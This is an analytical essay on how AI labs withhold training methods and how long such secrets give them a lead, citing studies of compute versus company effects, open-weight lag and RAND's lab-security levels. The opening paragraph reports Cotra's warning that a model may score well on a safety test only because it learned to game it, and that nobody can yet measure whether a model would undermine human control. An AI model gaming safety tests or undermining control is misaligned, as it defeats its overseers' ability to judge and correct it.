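Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. A financial auditor can certify a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants have agreed rules for what counts as accurate, but AI safety has no such rules. Cotra pointed out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on a safety test only because it has learned to game it.

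Still, an informed outside opinion with the evidence removed is better than none. Anthropic might not have shown METR the material without a right to redact it.

### The argument that secrecy is better than patents

In *Software's legal future*, Asay (2022) predicted that trade secrecy would become the software industry's most important form of protection, and argued that this was probably better for society than relying on other intellectual property. He wrote that much of an AI system's value lies in knowing how to combine well-known techniques, free software and data. Secrecy, unlike a patent, leaves others free to develop that know-how themselves. Even when a court finds that someone took a secret improperly, its order often lasts only as long as that person would have needed to develop the information alone.

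OpenAI's o1 is an example of how secrecy can leave outsiders better off than a patent would. A broad and valid patent might have let OpenAI stop American companies from using the similar methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot published in January 2025. The public may also have learned of a workable method sooner under secrecy. If OpenAI had applied for a patent when news of the project first appeared in November 2023, the application would normally have become public in May 2025, unless the patent office had granted the patent earlier.

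However, this outcome depended on two companies choosing to publish. If they had also kept their methods secret, every other developer would have had to repeat the search.

A more basic objection is that leading AI firms published their methods and hardly enforced their patents before they turned to secrecy, as the history of Google's transformer suggests. Asay makes a convincing case that secrecy is better than strict patent enforcement, but outsiders were not facing strict enforcement before, so they have lost access to knowledge without gaining any new freedom to use it.

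Secrecy may also help to pay for expensive research. If a method costs $50 million to find and earns its owner $10 million a month until competitors adopt it, the owner needs five months of exclusive use to break even. Publishing immediately might leave only two. A firm can share research more freely when it makes its money from something else, as Google did from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and depend much more on those models being better than the alternatives.

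The safety argument is the hardest to assess. Gross's wartime evidence suggests that secrecy can keep a dangerous technology from spreading, at least for a while. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might also welcome Anthropic's refusal to publish material that would speed up other developers. But the same redactions hide evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. People in the industry were debating whether to slow development further, and the public had to follow that debate without seeing most of METR's best evidence.

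### What the labs still publish

Secrecy about the main training methods has not ended open research in AI. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would publish all its safety research, although the redactions in METR's report show that it does not publish all evidence about risk. Developers of open-weight models often release technical reports too. In the transparency index, the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight others in every broad category, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba finished in the bottom half.

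OpenAI also still publishes some important algorithms. In October 2026 it released a faster way to multiply matrices, the large tables of numbers that neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying. The work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices this way grows as n²·²⁵, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), and outside researchers have since proved the result themselves. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, and formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the method taught in schools needs about a trillion multiplications, while n²·²⁵ is a billion.

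That comparison ignores constant factors, which have made earlier record-setting methods useless for matrices of any realistic size. If the new method has the same drawback, OpenAI earned a good deal of prestige and gave up little commercially. But if engineers can find a practical version, OpenAI's competitors will be able to use it to train their models more cheaply.

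## How long withheld methods give a lead

Methods have stayed secret for very different lengths of time. OpenAI had its reasoning method to itself for somewhere between four and fourteen months, while much of Google's ranking system stayed hidden for about 25 years. These famous cases may be unusual. Most measurements that cover many firms or many models put an AI developer's lead at between a few months and two years. They also suggest that the leading labs have owed their position more to computing power than to secret methods, though the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

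### Industrial secrets and the copying of GPT-3

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technology leaked. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

A competitor that knows how something works may still be unable to make it. The research managers whom Levin and colleagues surveyed at about the same time mostly thought a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented process. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the typical lag before one firm cited another's work was longer, at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are consistent with Mansfield's findings, because a firm can cite an idea only after doing some work of its own with it.

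Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises Ben Cottier's research on how other organisations caught up with GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By Cottier's estimate, DeepMind then delayed its own paper by about nine months, so OpenAI's lead ended well before outsiders could tell. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

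OpenAI had described GPT-3's method in print, so secrecy can explain little of those 23 months. Cottier thought the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train large models. He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing, including trial runs, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million, largely because it had newer chips, although published research and free software also helped. With a computing budget of $2 million, only the best three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3, but money could partly make up for skill, and with $10 million a team would have needed only about four people with some experience of large models.

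DeepMind and Google already had the computers and the engineers, but in Cottier's view they did not know that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. He guessed that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scale behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's estimate of something that never happened, but it fits the history of o1, where the most valuable thing for competitors to learn was that the approach worked.

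### Company effects in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of a company's own methods from the effect of computing power. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

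log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect.

The log-odds are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), where y is the score after correcting for lucky guesses. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

| Term | What it captures | Share of the differences in scores |
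|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The gain from doing more calculation | 32% |
| Period effect | Progress that developers shared over time | About 7% |
| Company effect | How much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute | 14% |
| Model effect | Everything else about the particular model | 47% |

When Mertens and colleagues looked only at ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the differences. Company effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included.

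Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by 0.79 gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for the last nine months of the data was 0.69, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in late 2024. By the same conversion, the most efficient companies did as well as small developers using about 61 times the compute, though DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3 times.

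The results are much less clear for the companies that keep the most secrets. The coefficients imply an advantage of roughly 10 times for OpenAI, 9 times for Anthropic and 13 times for xAI. But the standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so the data are also consistent with no advantage.

Mertens and colleagues also examined what changed between the best model in their first period and the best in their last. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The table gives the changes in log-odds, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

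| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the study, compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. For the small models, compute fell by a factor of 50 while the score rose slightly, and company methods contributed about as much as shared progress. So a secret method may do more to lower a lab's costs than to raise its best score. That can still be worth a great deal of money, since a lab that gets the same quality from a smaller model can charge less or keep more of the price.

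The result for the best models depends heavily on where the comparison starts. Llama 2 70B was the strongest model in the first period of the data, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-4, which was clearly better. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but only about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The smaller increase corresponds to 1.8 in log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest influence, but methods would look more important. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed it. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that relied on such guesses, and compute was still the largest influence.

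The study also excludes reasoning models, because its measure of compute omits the computation they do while answering. This leaves out o1, perhaps the clearest example of a valuable secret in the period. When the researchers included ten reasoning models, compute remained the main influence but mattered less at the frontier. The data end in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1. Most of the analysis uses a single test, although a mathematics test in an appendix gave broadly similar results, with a somewhat larger role for company methods.

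A company effect includes better training data, good engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers, so it is not a measure of secrets. Microsoft had one of the largest company effects. It is known for small models trained partly on text that larger models generated, and it has published papers on this approach.

However, the company effect probably misses some secrets. Each company has one fixed effect for the whole period, so a method that gave it an edge for six months would show up mostly in the model effects. These are large enough that, after allowing for release date and company, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range would need 41 times more compute to match one near the top. The equation would also count some benefits of secret methods as effects of compute. For example, OpenAI's undisclosed way of predicting GPT-4's performance made a huge training run less risky.

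### How far open-weight models lag behind

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a convenient measure of how long the leading labs stay ahead. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

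The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high or higher to when the open model's weights became public. Several leading releases were two to six months behind by this method. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model had first reached its score.

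Raschka's method tends to understate the lag, because closed models improve in jumps. When an open-weight model narrowly beats the old leader but falls well short of the new one, the method counts its lag only from the new one's release. It puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. But in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. SemiAnalysis found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

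The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. However, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on another index Kimi scored two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which it only equalled in Raschka's comparison, and ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

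A competitor can match a model's capability long before it learns how the original developer achieved it. It may distill the model or find another method that works equally well. Buck made this point about open-weight models, which probably rely heavily on distillation. The measurements of the capability lag also start when a closed model goes on sale, by which time its developer may have had the method for months.

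The lag can also outlast the secret, because a developer may know every important method but lack the chips to use them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. That would depend on having many users, so a competitor without them would still be behind even if it knew exactly how the training worked.

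Epoch AI's data include an example of how little compute a follower may need. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 148 on the index. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 80 times as many. The two scores are too close to rank with confidence, and Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 compute figure as speculative. But even if that figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 used more than eight times as much compute. Either Moonshot had better methods than xAI had half a year before, or it learned a lot from other companies' models, as Anthropic has alleged. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute decides almost everything, at least for reasoning models.

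### What a lab's own staff know

In May 2026 Buck tried to estimate the value of a frontier lab's private information with a thought experiment. An outside researcher chooses between seeing everything a lab's employees see and having a crystal ball that shows what the researcher would otherwise learn some months from now. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead. Lab employees whom Buck had asked typically gave a similar answer.

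Buck is an AI safety researcher who has many friends at the labs and hears a lot of rumours, so most outsiders would gain more from a look inside than Buck would. The estimate also concerns information that helps make AI safe. A competitor would care more about training methods, which Buck considered the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety. An employee also learns the secrets of just one lab, and often only some of them, while a crystal ball would show what every lab was about to reveal.

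A few secrets could last much longer than the average of 2.5 months. Buck's examples include o1 and the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Cottier estimated that following these laws would have cut the cost of a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the laws when DeepMind published them in 2022. So a method could stay secret from the public for some time without giving any leading lab an advantage over the others.

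### What longer protection would take

A lab that wants to keep its secrets longer has to guard against theft and careless talk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how labs could do this, drawing on 20 experts in AI and security. It lists 44 ways, in nine categories, to obtain an algorithmic insight without permission, including hacking, bribery, planting a job candidate and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

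A lab can keep its model weights on a few well-guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The one behind the transformer is short enough to give away in an overheard phone call. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

The report sets out five levels of security. Each adds precautions to those of the level below, to stop more capable attackers.

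| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic login security and encryption |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group, industrial spy or disloyal employee | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
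| 4 | Leading state intelligence service, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, possibly living quarters on site |

Employees are a special case at level 3, because they need far less money and skill to steal secrets than an outside group does. Linwei Ding, for example, pasted material from Google's files into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Level 3 includes controls on copying and pasting, and software that checks for confidential data leaving the network. These measures might have caught Ding much sooner.

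The higher levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people or computers hold all of it. At level 3, a lab keeps a list of who may enter each compartment. At level 4, it also separates the compartments with encryption, so that a spy working in one learns nothing about the rest. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

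This hinders research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that the first two levels would burden a lab little and that the third would be a noticeable burden. The last two would probably change how the whole organisation works and might need government help. Their experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worthwhile. Most of those with an intelligence background considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against foreign states, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted this. The report does not estimate how much any level would slow research or how many thefts it would prevent, so a lab would have little evidence for judging whether a level is worthwhile.

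Even perfect security would not stop a competitor from finding the same method independently. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to develop a method, spies would pass it to a rival two months later, and the rival would otherwise find it on its own in month 18. Without strict security, the lab leads by two months. If strict security stops the spies but slows research to 90% of its normal speed, the lab finishes after 13.3 months and leads by 4.7 months. But if the rival would have found the method on its own in month 15, the lead is only 1.7 months, and the lab would have done better to accept the theft. Strict security is therefore most useful for methods that competitors are unlikely to discover soon, but a lab can rarely be sure which those are.

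### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stricter secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American labs protected their methods no better than an ordinary start-up would, and that China could steal them easily. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He argued that better algorithms were making compute about three times as effective every year, so keeping them from China could give American labs an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought existing US limits on AI chip exports raised Chinese labs' computing costs only about threefold.

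These numbers depend on how long a secret lasts. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms improve by half a power of ten a year, so a lead is worth

compute advantage = 10^(0.5 × years of lead).

A two-year lead is equivalent to 10 times the compute, and a four-year lead to 100 times. But a lead of 14 months, the longest estimate for o1, is equivalent to 3.8 times the compute, and a four-month lead to only about 1.5 times. No measurement of AI methods so far supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that American labs would be years ahead if they could defend their secrets.

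That is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument, because he also predicted that the labs would fail to protect their secrets. Small gaps between American and Chinese models could mean that secrets leaked, or that competitors found the methods independently or copied the models' answers. The evidence on reasoning models favours independent discovery in at least one important case. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as one of the breakthroughs that America most needed to protect, and within a year DeepSeek and Moonshot had published working versions, apparently without stealing anything.

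Aschenbrenner cited trading firms as proof that companies can keep valuable secrets. Employees had said that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. The comparison suggests that staff can keep secrets, but it applies less well to secrets that a product might reveal. An AI lab that sells access to its models shows competitors that its new methods work and lets them query the models millions of times. A trading firm doesn't need to do either with a new strategy.

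Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security would slow American labs down by arguing that it is better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to advance faster and have China take everything. Each lab fears falling behind the others if it alone accepts the delay, so he wanted all of them to accept it, with help from the government. His argument is reasonable if China would otherwise steal nearly everything, but much weaker if most leads end through independent discovery, because a slower lab then loses some of its lead for little benefit.

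### Whether compute matters more

Mertens and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from their data, that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. Cottier also recommended that people who want to limit the spread of dangerous AI concentrate on compute, partly because it is easier to control than ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without chips, data and engineers, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

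But the gains from methods and compute multiply each other. RAND's report cites estimates that better algorithms make compute about three times as effective each year, while the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together these produce a 15-fold annual gain, roughly 40% of it from algorithms on a logarithmic scale. A company with many chips wastes much of its spending if its methods are poor, and one with few chips will struggle to train the largest models even with good methods. Chips are harder to get than methods, because a competitor can rediscover an idea but must buy or rent computing power from suppliers that governments can regulate. Compute therefore looks like the more dependable source of a lead lasting several years.

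*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even a lasting advantage in compute may not keep a lab ahead, depending on how one measures ability. The paper compares a developer whose spending on compute grows every year with one whose budget stays fixed. On any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, the developer with the fixed budget eventually catches up, because both approach that maximum. The gap never closes on many scores that have no maximum.

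For example, one model might get each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point. But the first model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of completing one of 693 steps. A customer who needs short answers might not pay extra for the better model, while one who wants a week's work done without supervision would.

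Fogelson and colleagues assumed that the leader and the smaller developer benefit equally from progress in algorithms, which is less realistic now that the leading labs withhold their best methods. If the smaller developer has to rediscover those methods, it improves more slowly. It would still eventually catch up on any score that has a maximum, but that could take long enough to make the leader's secrets very profitable.

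### If AI does the research

Most of these estimates are for a period when people did nearly all the research. Buck expected competition to keep pushing labs to release models quickly, which would make inside knowledge less valuable for a while. That could reverse if one lab's AI systems sped up its research and it pulled clearly ahead. With less pressure from competitors, the lab could keep its best models for internal use, and outsiders would learn about new methods much later.

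A short lead would also matter more if AI sped up research. A lab working five times as fast would make as much progress in two months as it used to make in ten. If a competitor without such AI still needed six months to rediscover a method, the leading lab would meanwhile do research that used to take two and a half years, and the competitor would fall further behind with every discovery.

However, the competitor might have similar AI. Open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so followers may soon be able to automate research too. If both companies work five times as fast, rediscovering a secret method takes about five weeks instead of six months. Companies still have to test each idea on real chips, so the one with more compute could try more ideas at once.

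AI could make secrets easier or harder to keep. A lab that uses AI in place of some researchers has fewer people who might talk or leave for a competitor. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that a coding assistant with access to a whole company's files might reveal one team's secrets to another, which would defeat the purpose of keeping their work separate.

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of an AI system that could do AI research. With enough chips to run many copies of that system, China could find the victim's other training methods without stealing them, whereas stealing one method would give it only that method, and the victim could still move on to the next.
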